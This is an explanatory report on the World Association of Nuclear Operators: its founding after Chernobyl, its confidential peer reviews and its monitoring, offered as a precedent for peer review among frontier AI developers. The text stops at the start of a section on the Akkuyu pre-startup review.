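# The World Association of Nuclear Operators as a model for international peer review among AI developers

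## What is WANO, and why is it compared with a body for AI developers?

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is a private, non-profit association of the companies and state bodies that run nuclear power plants. Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded it in Moscow on 15 May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident. It is best known for peer review. A team of engineers and managers, mostly from other members, visits a plant, compares its practices with agreed standards of good practice and reports the weaknesses to the plant's senior management. WANO's members run nearly every commercial reactor in the world, but it has no legal power over them. AI governance researchers have taken an interest in such nuclear industry bodies because a few competing companies, some in rival states, build the most capable AI systems.

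### Who answers for the safety of a nuclear plant

An operator is the company or state body that runs a nuclear plant. In the United States, most operators are electricity utilities with private shareholders. Elsewhere the state often owns the operator, as with Rosenergoatom in Russia and EDF in France. The operator employs and trains the control room staff, decides when to take a pump out of service for repair, and investigates when something goes wrong.

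A national regulator is the government agency that decides whether an operator may run a nuclear plant. The American regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which works through licensing, inspection and enforcement, according to INPO's *Our Partners*. It writes binding rules and checks that operators follow them, but its *United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026, places the primary responsibility for a plant's safety on the licence holder. A national regulator's authority also ends at the border, so the NRC cannot order changes at a plant in France or China, even though an accident there could affect the American industry.

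The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is part of the United Nations system. It works across borders, but its members are governments. Outside the industry it is best known for safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. It has much less authority over the safety of power plants. It publishes safety standards and hosts the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, under which states report on how they meet their safety obligations and review one another's reports. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, the convention relies on the parties' common interest in safety and has no system of control and sanction.

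The IAEA also sends its own Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs) to compare plants' operation with its standards. It has run these missions since 1982 and had completed nearly 200 by late 2017. OSART missions resemble WANO's peer reviews, but they take place at a government's request and their teams include staff from regulators, while WANO reviews are conducted among operators.

### Three Mile Island and the American model

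The idea that nuclear operators should inspect one another arose in the United States after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, one of the plant's two reactors partially melted down. ENEC's *Three Mile Island*, an account by the nuclear company of the United Arab Emirates, attributes the accident to a combination of equipment faults, design problems and mistakes by workers. The plant released a small amount of radioactive material, with no detectable effect on health, but the accident was still the most serious in the history of American commercial nuclear power. It raised doubts about whether valid licences and federal rules were enough to ensure that utilities ran their plants safely.

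American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a page by NEI, the industry's policy organisation. An early account from inside the industry, published by the National Academies, credits the recommendation to a committee that the industry formed soon after the accident. President Carter also appointed an inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, whose *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* already referred to INPO as "recently created" in October 1979. Short histories often present INPO as the industry's response to the commission, but INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says only that the commission helped to influence the industry's decision. Most likely, the utilities saw what a presidential inquiry would probably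 ask for and acted before it finished.

The commission's reasoning is the case for having a body like INPO. It wanted strict government standards, but it argued that meeting a regulation does not guarantee safety, and that the industry must therefore also "set and police its own standards of excellence" and submit to independent evaluations. It also asked for the systematic collection of reports of faults, near misses and accidents, so that other plants could avoid repeating them. Ten years before WANO existed, the commission wanted an international network to carry those reports quickly to everyone affected.

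INPO, based in Atlanta, evaluates each American plant on site, accredits the training of plant staff, analyses events and circulates the lessons, and sends help to plants that need it. Every organisation licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member. INPO had 27 members in 2007 and 22 in 2025. Licence holders have kept up their membership throughout, so the fall probably reflects mergers among utilities more than departures. But *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, from E&E News, reports that several reactor startups are balking at joining.

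Jeff Place, INPO's executive vice president for industry strategy, told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that INPO has about 300 staff of its own and another 60 or so on loan from the industry, and that chief executives of the utilities sit on its board. When a review or INPO's continuous monitoring finds a large enough gap between a plant's performance and the standard, INPO writes an "area for improvement", a formal record of the weakness and its causes, and works with the plant to close the gap. WANO's reviewers use the same term.

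Place calls INPO a "self-regulator", though it does not enforce the law. It measures plants against objectives that the industry helped to write and that often go beyond what the NRC requires. It also covers matters that the NRC does not usually touch, such as the performance of a utility's corporate management. The NRC still carries out its own inspections. Because INPO works within one country, with one regulator and one legal system, it can put stronger pressure on a slow member than WANO can.

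### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, during a test at the fourth reactor of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine, the reactor's power surged out of control. Explosions tore the reactor and its building open, and a fire carried radioactive material into the air for days. The fallout was heaviest in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, but the wind took some of it over much of Europe, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it before the Soviet government had announced any accident. Operators in other countries suffered too, although they had no part in the accident and many ran reactors of a quite different design, because voters and politicians did not judge nuclear power plant by plant. Italians voted against it in a referendum in November 1987, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. Place, speaking about new reactor companies forty years later, describes the same exposure in terms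 of "social license", saying that a significant event at any one plant makes trouble for the whole industry because each utility depends on the public's willingness to have such plants nearby. WANO (2026) draws the same lesson in its statement on the accident's fortieth anniversary. Operators therefore had a selfish reason to care how well plants abroad were run, even in hostile countries, but their own national regulators could not act on that concern.

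### What WANO does, and how large it is

WANO's *Our mission* states that the association's purpose is to "maximise the safety and reliability of nuclear power plants worldwide". Members pursue this by assessing one another, comparing performance, exchanging information and copying what works. The stated aim is to raise every operator to the level of the best.

Published figures for WANO's size differ, partly because sources define membership differently. In May 2026 WANO counted more than 125 members, which together ran more than 460 reactors. Some reference works give 130 members, and the World Nuclear Association still has an older figure of 115 operators in 34 countries. WANO's *Who are our members* explains that INPO represents all American operators within WANO and that a single Japanese body represents all the Japanese ones. World Nuclear News' *WANO prepares for growth of new nuclear*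 instead treats each reactor as a member. The number of reactors is the better guide to WANO's reach, and recent sources consistently put it at about 460. Another 60 or so are under construction, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear operators' group WANO says plant safety 'has no borders'*, and WANO has created an early category of membership for organisations that are still preparing or building their first plant.

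Membership is voluntary. Each member affiliates with at least one regional centre, through which WANO serves and reviews it, and pays fees to both that centre and the London office. The four regional centres are in Atlanta (run by INPO), Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. WANO's *Governance and structure* also lists a support centre in Shanghai, which WANO is developing into a fifth regional centre. The London office oversees the association and handles its formal links with the IAEA. It is small, with 62 staff according to WANO's *London Office*.

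WANO has renamed its programmes several times, but the work under the names has stayed fairly constant:

- **Peer review.** Each member receives a review every four years, according to WANO. The team records areas for improvement for the plant's management, and it also notes good practices that other members could copy. The first took place in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary.
- **Operating experience and performance data.** Plants report events to their regional centre, which checks the reports for clarity and passes them to the whole membership. When WANO sees a serious problem or a pattern, it can issue a Significant Operating Experience Report with recommendations that every plant should act on. It issued one six days after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and within two months, the World Nuclear Association says, every other nuclear plant in the world had sent a detailed response.
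- **Member support.** A plant with a particular problem can ask for guidelines, a visiting team or simply an introduction. Tom Mitchell, WANO's chairman from 2019, gave the example of replacing steam generators in World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*. A plant that faces the job for the first time can ask its regional centre to put it in touch with one that has already done it, and learn what went wrong there.
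- **Training.** WANO runs workshops, seminars and leadership courses for its members' staff.

WANO is not a regulator and can neither grant nor withdraw a licence. It also doesn't lobby for nuclear power or advise on which reactor design to buy. Mitchell gives practical reasons for this. Other organisations already speak for the industry, and WANO works best when operators can talk openly with one another. WANO keeps a low public profile for the same reason, since a plant manager will be more reluctant to show visitors a weakness that might appear in the press.

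WANO is legally a company limited by guarantee, a common form for British non-profits, and is registered in England and Wales. No government signed or ratified a treaty to create it. The IAEA's *Operators*, an older web page, says that WANO has no direct association with governments. That is a fair description of the association but less true of its members, because several of the largest are state companies, whose directors cannot be wholly independent of the ministry above them.

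### Frontier developers

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. American frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. DeepSeek and Alibaba are leading Chinese developers, and Mistral, in France, is the best-known European company in the field. Many frontier developers have published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. These capabilities include helping with biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and acting without human direction. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes these documents as voluntary and says the companies write and enforce them themselves.

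AI is compared with nuclear power because a few competing companies, some based in rival states, run a technology whose accidents could cross borders. A serious failure at one company could also lead to public anger or strict regulation for the others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that international governance could focus on five to ten of the biggest companies, far fewer than the number of operators in WANO.

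Writers on AI often draw on nuclear precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from them, on subjects including the early control of new technologies, international agreements and domestic safety rules. It notes that critics often object to proposals based on nuclear precedents because the two fields differ. Much of the wider discussion is about nuclear weapons, but Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, look at civil nuclear power and aviation, two industries in which companies formed their own safety bodies.

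## How did operators in rival states agree to form one association?

Operators took three years after Chernobyl to found WANO, much longer than American utilities took to set up INPO. Soviet and Western specialists began by discussing the accident. Executives then agreed in Paris in 1987 that they needed an international body, and a steering group led by Lord Marshall, the chairman of a British utility, wrote its charter. When it launched in Moscow in May 1989, the association required fairly little of its members, and it did not review a plant until 1992.

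### From Chernobyl to Paris

Soviet officials began talking to foreign specialists about Chernobyl within months of the accident. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, a Soviet delegation described what had happened, and the participants agreed on thirteen areas for further cooperation, including operator training and control room layout. Marshall discussed several of the follow-up meetings directly with the head of the Soviet delegation.

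Marshall was a theoretical physicist who had run Britain's Harwell nuclear laboratory. From 1982 he chaired the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state company that generated electricity for England and Wales. Mayer, Harper and Powell (2009) write in *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Walter Charles Marshall* that a long British argument over reactor design left him with a reputation as a negotiator who could lead "a divided and quarrelsome industry". He had been quick to publicise the design flaws of the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl. He also had a problem at home, and spent much of his time at the CEGB after 1986 repairing the image of nuclear power in Britain.

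Contacts increased in the autumn of 1987. About 40 countries sent experts to an IAEA conference in Vienna that ended on 2 October. Soviet officials gave a press conference there about their nuclear programme (Bennett, Fischer and Nechaev, *Nuclear power performance & safety*, 1987). They included Nikolai Lukonin, who led the nuclear power ministry created after the Chernobyl accident.

EDF, the French utility, hosted the planning meeting for WANO in Paris that same October, and Marshall chaired it. Zack Pate, who ran INPO at the time and later chaired WANO, recalled the meeting in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002). He said that top executives from 29 countries attended, though other accounts put the number at 30 of the 32 countries with nuclear plants. Virtually all of the executives, he said, committed themselves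 to the need for an international safety organisation. By the autumn of 1988 Marshall was chairing the steering group that drafted WANO's charter.

### Moscow, 15 May 1989

Marshall and Lukonin hosted the founding meeting together, and almost every operator of a commercial reactor joined. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*, a report from that day, the organisers said nearly all of the 150 bodies running nuclear plants, in 31 countries, had come to sign the charter. Some later histories give about 140 delegates from 29 countries.

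Marshall opened the meeting by admitting that the industry had acted late, and he was unusually frank for an executive. He said the world would have been better off if the utilities had done this years before, and added, "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us."

The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) lists the association's stated aims as faster exchange of information on reactor design and operation, a shared database for utilities, and direct contact between staff at different plants. Both newspapers also reported that the operators wanted to improve the industry's public image. *Fort Calhoun Station* (Lukowski, 2017), a history of a Nebraska plant whose company president signed in Moscow, adds that the signatories agreed to provide detailed information about mishaps and abnormal events. This was a large promise for Soviet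 operators because their government had at first kept quiet about Chernobyl.

The founders elected Marshall chairman of the governing board. Three weeks later, on 6 June, he and Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, signed a memorandum in Vienna. In it, the two organisations agreed to exchange technical reports and reviews of operating experience and to attend each other's meetings where useful, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of the British Parliament.

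### The terms of the bargain

Five terms made the association acceptable to operators who had reasons to distrust one another. The founders said little in public about what they feared, so one has to infer some of their reasons from how the terms worked.

WANO's members were operators rather than governments. When a member of the British Parliament asked which officials the Department of Energy had sent to Moscow, the minister, Michael Spicer, replied that it had sent none because WANO was "independent of Government", according to Hansard. This overstated its independence, since Lukonin was a government minister and the British state owned Marshall's company. But the membership rule put the people responsible for running plants in charge of the discussion, instead of the diplomats who would have represented governments in an intergovernmental body. That made it easier to discuss valves or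 training separately from other Cold War disputes.

American officials saw the same advantage. In autumn 1989, one who was planning a new safety exchange with the Soviet Union wrote, in a letter held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that the main exchange on plant operation should be between American industry, such as INPO or utility officials, and the people responsible for Soviet plants. Operators had their own reasons for wanting some distance from the state. In *The International Framework For Nuclear Power*, a speech to a WANO general meeting in Paris, the head of the IAEA joked that his hosts might sometimes see their government as an adversary meddling in their business, and that he represented some 120 governments.

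WANO also took no regulatory powers. No government was likely to let foreign engineers give orders to its plants, and no operator wanted a second regulator. The founders left out inspection as well. Peer reviews "were not a WANO program" at first, Pate told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The operators who signed in Moscow had agreed to exchange information and visits, not to let a foreign team judge their work, which limits the founding's value as a precedent for international inspection.

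The decision not to lobby followed a similar logic, because a body that campaigned for nuclear power would have found it harder to be frank about bad plants. The line between safety work and promotion was less clear at the launch than it later became, because there was talk of improving the industry's image. The founders most likely expected fewer accidents to improve that image without campaigning.

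WANO kept its dealings with members confidential to address the fear that an honest report would reach a newspaper or a regulator. World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* says that a strict confidentiality code covers all the programmes, and that WANO considers it essential to open exchange. Thirteen years after WANO's founding, Pate, a former head of INPO, still disclosed almost nothing about any particular member when he appeared before the regulators of his own country, the United States. Their chairman, Richard Meserve, asked what WANO had learned about Russia's oldest reactors, while acknowledging that its dealings with members were confidential. Pate praised the efforts of his Russian colleagues and called their pressurised water reactors rugged. Meserve then said he would not ask about the RBMK, the Chernobyl type. When another commissioner asked about relations between regulators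 and industry abroad, Pate said that some countries had regulators without enough independence or authority, but declined to name them.

Finally, the founders agreed on a structure of four regional centres, with only a small office in London to coordinate them. Pate credited the regions with helping WANO overcome barriers of language and culture. The regional structure probably eased a political worry too. The obvious place for a single headquarters was Atlanta, where INPO already had the staff and the methods. With four centres, Soviet operators could work through an office in Moscow, and neither bloc had to accept the other's headquarters. By 2002 each region had three members on the governing board, however many reactors it had.

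The structure also let members keep their existing arrangements. Pate said the founders "basically married" WANO and INPO. They put the Atlanta centre in INPO's building and gave American utilities credit within WANO for taking part in INPO's programmes. But the structure left the London office with so little authority that Pate, near the end of his chairmanship, was still trying to strengthen it so that it could challenge the regions.

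### From visits to reviews

Members started with exchange visits, the least demanding form of cooperation. Visitors could look around and ask questions without writing a judgement on anyone. One of the earliest exchanges, in August 1989, linked the Catawba plant in South Carolina with the Zaporizhzhia plant in Soviet Ukraine.

Lukowski describes one such visit to Fort Calhoun, a plant in Nebraska that received its first Soviet visitors in September 1991, after 18 years of operation. Anatoly Kontsevoy, the director of WANO's Moscow centre, and his translator toured the control room and the turbine building. They also watched an INPO evaluation, because Kontsevoy wanted to start something similar in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union broke up three months later, but the exchanges continued. *The Hatch-Smolensk exchange* reports that in the summer of 1992 WANO sponsored an exchange between the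 Hatch plant in Georgia and the Smolensk plant in Russia, which runs three reactors of the Chernobyl type. The American team included the managers responsible for operations, maintenance, training and radiation protection, who could compare their own work with that of their Russian counterparts.

In 1994 seven people from the Khmelnytskyi plant in Ukraine spent ten days at the American plant at Fort Calhoun. The Ukrainian plant's director, Victor Sapronov, said the Americans had answered all their questions in full. He explained that his own plant had 5,500 employees but needed only 1,200 to run it. The rest worked elsewhere in the town, for instance at the hotel or the swimming pool. Such details matter for a later review because a visitor who doesn't know how a plant is organised can easily mistake a difference for a fault.

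Members also began to compare their plants' performance. WANO's history page dates the performance indicator programme to 1990, which is consistent with Pate having data from more than 350 reactors for that year. Plants reported a common set of measures to a central database, including unplanned losses of output, workers' exposure to radiation and industrial accidents. Each plant gave up a little privacy but could now see how it compared with the others, which it could not have done alone. Pate told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that managers wanted to know which quartile they were in, and that those near the bottom sought out better plants and copied them without prompting from WANO.

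WANO carried out its first peer review in February 1992 at the Paks plant in Hungary. The team based its method on INPO's evaluations. It praised the plant's control room staff, training and housekeeping, and recorded weaknesses in the use of written procedures, equipment tagging, shift handovers and the loading of electrical cable trays. An experienced operator can spot everyday matters like these in a reactor of unfamiliar design.

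Paks, which had four Soviet-designed reactors, was a favourable place to begin because it had a good operating record and was used to outsiders. In the 1980s it had invited specialists from Finland and Czechoslovakia to join reviews by its Soviet supplier, and an IAEA team had inspected it in 1988. The Paks review therefore showed that the method could work on a Soviet design, but not that a reluctant operator would accept it.

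WANO carried out two trial reviews in each region in 1992 and 1993. According to Pate, the reviewed plants gave favourable reports at the general meetings, and this slowly won over the others. He said peer review became an established programme in about 1995, six years after WANO was founded. Reviews were still voluntary then.

Marshall also set up a users group for Soviet-built reactors in the same years. After the Soviet Union broke up, its plants belonged to several new states. Mayer and colleagues describe the group as a way for their operators to collaborate in a "non-political way". Marshall gave up the WANO chairmanship in April 1993 but stayed on as an ambassador for the association, and lobbied Western countries for money and technology to make the Soviet-built reactors safer.

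### Why the agreement held

WANO's *Safety is everyone's business* gives the usual explanation, that industry leaders set their differences aside because an accident anywhere hurt them all. WANO has an interest in telling its story this way, but people said much the same at the time. Soviet experts toured American nuclear sites in October 1987, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Experts Laud U.S. Nuclear Safety* quotes Lando Zech, then chairman of the NRC, on the main lesson of the visit: "our accident is their accident; their accident is our accident". The press reports from Moscow also support this explanation, since they mention the industry's image.

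Damage to the industry's standing was clearly a motive, but it can't be the whole explanation. The accident at Three Mile Island had already hurt operators abroad, and Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power the following year. Yet operators didn't form a worldwide association until ten years after the accident, even though the Kemeny Commission had asked for an international reporting network.

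By 1987 Soviet officials under Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, were discussing failures with foreigners in a way that would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier. The visitors of October 1987 said that their own country's safety standards had to improve. In the summer of 1989 the American and Soviet governments exchanged nuclear inspectors under a protocol signed the year before. The American inspectors reported to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that staff at all levels of the Soviet regulator voiced frustration at being unable to correct weaknesses in reactor design. No Soviet body could have joined WANO on useful terms without permission to speak this openly. Openness also gave Soviet operators access to Western methods and, later, a prominent advocate for Western aid. This explanation is supported by strong evidence and accounts for the timing better than any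 other.

INPO accounts for the form that the association took. The catalogue entry for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (2024) release of its 1989 correspondence about the Moscow meeting described WANO as a "significant extension of INPO concept". Pate said that WANO's programmes were quite similar to INPO's under different names. The founders didn't have to invent a method or argue about whether one could work, because they could go to Nebraska and watch INPO's in use. This could have sped up the agreement without being the reason for it. But the founders left out INPO's evaluations at the start, and by 2002 WANO still had no equivalent of INPO's formal accreditation of training.

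The remaining explanation is that the founders weren't competing for customers. The CEGB could not sell electricity in Ukraine, and EDF could not take business from a utility in Nebraska. A plant manager could show a foreign visitor how to prevent mistakes in the control room without losing the company a sale. When two engineers came from Taiwan in 1992 to study Fort Calhoun's work on human error, the supervisor said his team was flattered and happy to share it. The explanation is plausible and fits the structure of the industry, but none of the founders quoted here gave it as a reason. WANO also outlived the old monopolies in some countries. British Energy, a private company that sold power in a competitive market, chose to have a WANO review every three years, though WANO's goal was only one every six years. This shows that an established association can survive competition among its members,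 but it is weaker evidence that direct rivals, as the leading AI developers are, would have founded one.

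## How does a WANO peer review work, step by step?

A WANO peer review compares how a plant runs with a written description of how an excellent plant would run. The main visit takes about two weeks, but preparation starts months earlier and a follow-up visit usually comes two years later. The plant receives a report on its strengths and weaknesses, and its chief executive receives a confidential rating. The public normally learns only what the operator chooses to announce.

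Three accounts describe the procedure in detail. Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, took part in his first review in 2013 and wrote about the process in *Nuclear Engineering International*. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) is a study by outside researchers, based on WANO's documents and discussions with its staff. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) is a guideline for managers about to start a new reactor. The accounts agree on the main steps, but some of their timings differ because they cover different years and types of review.

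### The written standard

Reviewers work from a document called the Performance Objectives and Criteria. Each objective describes a result a plant should achieve, and the criteria under it give the specifics. WANO's *Performance Objectives Factsheet* (2023) lists 50 objectives but leaves out the criteria. Most of the objectives concern work at the plant, such as operations, maintenance, chemistry, training and fire protection, and seven concern the company's headquarters. Under the objective on human performance, for example, the plant should set standards of behaviour that make errors less likely and build them into its procedures and training.

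A plant does not have to meet every criterion to achieve excellence in an area. WANO presents the objectives as suitable for every reactor technology and culture, so an American engineer can use them at a Russian-designed plant. But objectives this general leave a lot to the reviewer's judgement. Wahlström and colleagues pointed out that reviewers bring their own unwritten ideas of good performance. These ideas help them notice problems that a checklist would miss, but also make it hard to define what should count as a problem.

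The standard covers how people run and maintain the plant. WANO does not evaluate the reactor's design or recommend changes to it, according to a 2018 article in Nuclear Plant Journal. Since the Fukushima accident, its teams have also checked whether a plant properly manages the design features that keep the reactor safe.

### Choosing the team and preparing the plant

WANO staffs a standard review with a team leader and up to 25 experienced people from member organisations. According to Kovynev, the leader needs at least ten years in the industry and experience as a plant manager or in a comparable post, so that the plant's managers will treat the leader as an equal. The other reviewers need at least five years, and experience at the level of a supervisor, shift manager or department head. Whenever possible, the team includes someone from each regional centre.

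When Wahlström and colleagues studied the process, reviewers received only their direct costs. The system therefore depends on operators' willingness to lend some of their best people to other companies for several weeks. WANO recruited team members only from nuclear plants to build trust. The researchers suggested occasionally adding safety managers from airlines, chemical companies or hospitals.

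Before the review, the plant sends the team a package of documents that includes organisation charts, procedures, performance data, analyses of past events and a self-assessment. Kovynev says that reviewers get the package about six months ahead, while under the 2025 guideline new plants should send it at least one month ahead. The team leader visits the plant in advance to agree the scope and explain the method. The reviewers receive training, study the package and note possible weaknesses to check when they arrive.

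The guideline advises managers of a new reactor to set up a preparation team about 18 months before the review. This team organises a self-assessment in every area, and senior managers question the results. The plant also names a counterpart for each reviewer, usually the most senior manager in that area. A host representative from the plant joins the review team as a full-time member, attends its meetings and challenges conclusions that seem inaccurate.

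A plant that prepares early can fix real faults before the reviewers arrive, but the preparation can also turn into rehearsal for the review. Wahlström and colleagues noted that some plants assessed themselves partly to reduce the number of problems that reviewers would record.

### Two weeks on site

The review team stays at the plant for at least "ten long working days", according to Kovynev. The team begins by touring the plant in groups to look for facts worth pursuing. Reviewers then spend most of their time watching people work, interviewing staff and checking documents. Two reviewers usually share an area, but they often work separately to cover more of it.

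Reviewers also watch control room crews on a full-scale simulator, a replica of the control room connected to a computer model of the reactor. This lets them see how a crew handles equipment failures that nobody would cause on purpose in a real plant. At new plants, reviewers often do this on a separate visit before the main stage, and they explain any weaknesses to the plant's staff before they leave.

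Each day, reviewers go over their notes with their counterparts, who can correct factual mistakes, and then compare findings with the rest of the team. Under the 2025 guideline, the team spends the first week on individual areas such as maintenance or chemistry. Over the middle weekend, it picks the issues that need more investigation. In the second week, it looks for causes that cut across departments, including the plant's safety culture and its leaders' ability to find and fix problems themselves. The team can stay longer or come back if it does not yet have an accurate picture.

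Language differences slow the review. Kovynev called them a serious obstacle, though good interpreters helped. Reviewers can also mistake a foreign practice for a bad one. Wahlström and colleagues had heard of team members with very strong opinions about practices that merely differed from those at home. WANO covered this problem in its training, and the team leader had to settle such disagreements among reviewers.

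### From observations to areas for improvement

A reviewer's notes should record facts rather than opinions and not criticise individuals. Under the guideline, plant managers should not use the notes to discipline anyone, because staff would then be less open with the current review team and the next one. The guideline treats a worker's mistake as a possible sign of a wider problem.

The team asks "so what?" about every observation, according to Wahlström and colleagues. Suppose one reviewer sees a technician skip a step in a written procedure, which may mean little on its own. Another reviewer then finds an out-of-date procedure in a different workshop, and a third hears from a supervisor that staff rarely consult the procedures. The team groups the three observations under one heading and asks what could happen if the pattern continued. If it could realistically threaten safety or reliability,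 the team writes it up as an area for improvement.

Kovynev says reviewers can write up a weakness that has not yet done any harm if it could affect safety or reliability. The write-up gives the supporting facts, the extent of the problem, its possible consequences and its likely causes. Reviewers also tell managers which declines the managers missed and which of their corrective actions did not work.

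When recording strengths, the team looks especially for cases where the plant dealt with a problem and then achieved much better results.

### The chief executive, the report and the rating

Near the end of the visit, the team discusses its findings with the plant's managers to make sure they accept the facts. At an exit meeting, it then presents the most important weaknesses to the operator's chief executive, who controls the budget and can commit the company to fixing them. According to Wahlström and colleagues, in the early 2000s the team leader instead spent three to five weeks finishing the report before presenting it.

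Staff at the regional centre check the team's findings independently, so that one team does not judge much more harshly than another. According to Kovynev, only the regional centres and the reviewed company receive the report, and WANO does not discuss it with anyone else. According to the 2025 guideline, the members' website contains results from reviews, but the guideline does not explain how much detail other members can see. It mentions giving them "generic information" about weaknesses, so they may see mostly summaries. An operator can share its results with its national regulator as far as its obligations to WANO allow.

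Wahlström and colleagues observed that the results of IAEA reviews often became public in some form, which tended to make the reports diplomatic. They thought WANO's confidential reviews could be more candid and therefore more useful to the plant. The argument is plausible, but outsiders cannot compare the two sets of reports to test it because WANO's are not public.

After the review, WANO gives the plant an overall numerical rating. *Nuclear Plant Journal* describes it as a measure of the plant's general standard of safety relative to the rest of the world's nuclear industry. The rating is confidential and quickly shows the chief executive where the plant stands. According to the World Nuclear Association, INPO rates American plants on four levels, and the rating directly affects their insurance premiums. The *Nuclear Plant Journal* article does not give the scale of WANO's rating or mention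 any such financial effect.

### After the team leaves

The plant writes a response to each area for improvement, giving a cause, actions, the people responsible and deadlines. The 2025 guideline recommends working through a "gap", a "driver", an "action" and a "result". In the example above, the gap is that staff do not follow written procedures. The driver might be that the procedures are out of date and hard to use. The action would be to rewrite them, and the result could be a measured fall in skipped steps. The guideline warns against responses that only promise more investigation or data collection.

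The regional centre helps with problems the plant struggles to solve, for instance by sending specialists or running a workshop. About two years after the review, a smaller team, often including some of the original reviewers, returns for a shorter visit. It concentrates on the earlier areas for improvement and judges whether the plant's actions have worked.

The same problems often came back. Wahlström and colleagues suggested that findings might be too abstract to connect with everyday work or might reflect organisational dilemmas with no good solution, or that managers might have too many urgent tasks. WANO staff acknowledged the difficulty but had no clear view of how best to deal with it. The paper is more than 20 years old, and WANO has since begun contacting plants much more often.

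### Reviews of new plants and of headquarters

Members must host a pre-startup review for each new reactor, usually after the main tests at operating temperature and before workers first load fuel. A newly built plant has to change from a construction site into an organisation that runs a reactor. Many incidents occur in the early months, according to the World Nuclear Association, and the reactor destroyed at Three Mile Island was almost new.

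Pre-startup reviewers have their own version of the performance objectives. They concentrate on safety systems and give little attention to equipment on the electricity-generating side. Some programmes will not be running yet, so the team has to judge whether the plans for them are good enough.

The most serious findings are called "safety significant", meaning they would threaten nuclear safety if the plant loaded fuel or started the reactor without fixing them. Under the guideline, the plant should fix them before taking that step. They typically involve the performance of control room crews, control of the nuclear reaction, fire protection, or keeping loose objects out of equipment. WANO has no legal power to stop a plant that goes ahead anyway, but it has other means of pressure, which a later section describes.

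The schedule leaves little time for major repairs because the review comes shortly before fuel loading. One part of the guideline sets it one to two months before, and another sets it two to four months before. WANO may carry out a new review if start-up stops for more than a year. The unit's first ordinary peer review takes place about two years after it is connected to the grid.

A corporate peer review looks at the company's headquarters instead of a plant, since headquarters may make decisions such as cutting a plant's maintenance budget. The review covers governance, oversight, staffing and communications. By 2018 every member had received at least one, and WANO required another every six years.

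WANO can sometimes count another organisation's review towards an operator's obligations to WANO, if it judges that review to be as thorough as its own. A regional director can also narrow a new reactor's pre-startup review if an IAEA team has recently reviewed some of the same areas.

### What happens between full reviews

Reports of events at other plants affect a review at several stages. A plant with a serious problem can send out a notification before anyone fully understands the cause, and a detailed analysis later. WANO's staff brief a review team on the relevant lessons before it travels, and the team then checks whether the plant under review has carried out the recommendations in WANO's Significant Operating Experience Reports. After the visit, the regional centre compares the findings with those from other plants. If the same weakness keeps appearing, WANO can address it across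 the membership.

Performance data help reviewers decide where to look. For most of WANO's history, its main feedback to a plant came from a full review every few years, and a plant could decline significantly between visits. INPO already monitored American plants every quarter, and WANO's Atlanta centre extended the practice to its members outside the United States. Several plants began pilots for a wider improvement programme in 2021, according to WANO (2021), and one pilot tested what became "enhanced performance monitoring".

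Under this system, WANO collects about 60 indicators from each reactor every quarter. In World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*, WANO chief executive Naoki Chigusa gave the example of a growing maintenance backlog, which can show that a plant is struggling before any important equipment fails. WANO chose the indicators by using machine learning to analyse more than 1,000 past peer reviews for early signs of serious problems. *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends* (Dalton, 2026) reported that the system covered more than 400 reactors by the end of 2025.

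According to WANO, its staff first discuss the results at a collegial review meeting, where they check that they have identified the plant's weaknesses correctly and decide how much attention it needs. They then present their conclusions to the plant's managers at an executive review meeting. A plant in decline can receive extra visits and other help before its next full review. The full review still takes place every four years, but it can concentrate on evaluation while WANO uses the quarterly data to track progress.

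This should help WANO notice trouble earlier, although Chigusa gave no figures on how often its predictions are correct. The indicators also cover less than a visit does. Their seven areas include operations, engineering and maintenance, but not radiation protection, fire protection or emergency preparedness. Reviewers on site are probably still WANO's main check on those subjects.

### Akkuyu, autumn 2026

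The pre-startup review of Akkuyu unit 1, Turkey's first power reactor, shows how a review works at a new plant. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, is building the plant under an arrangement in which the builder also owns and operates it. Nearly all public information about the review comes from news outlets repeating statements by Rosatom and the operator, Akkuyu Nuclear. These statements are good evidence for dates and participants but weak on how well the plant did.

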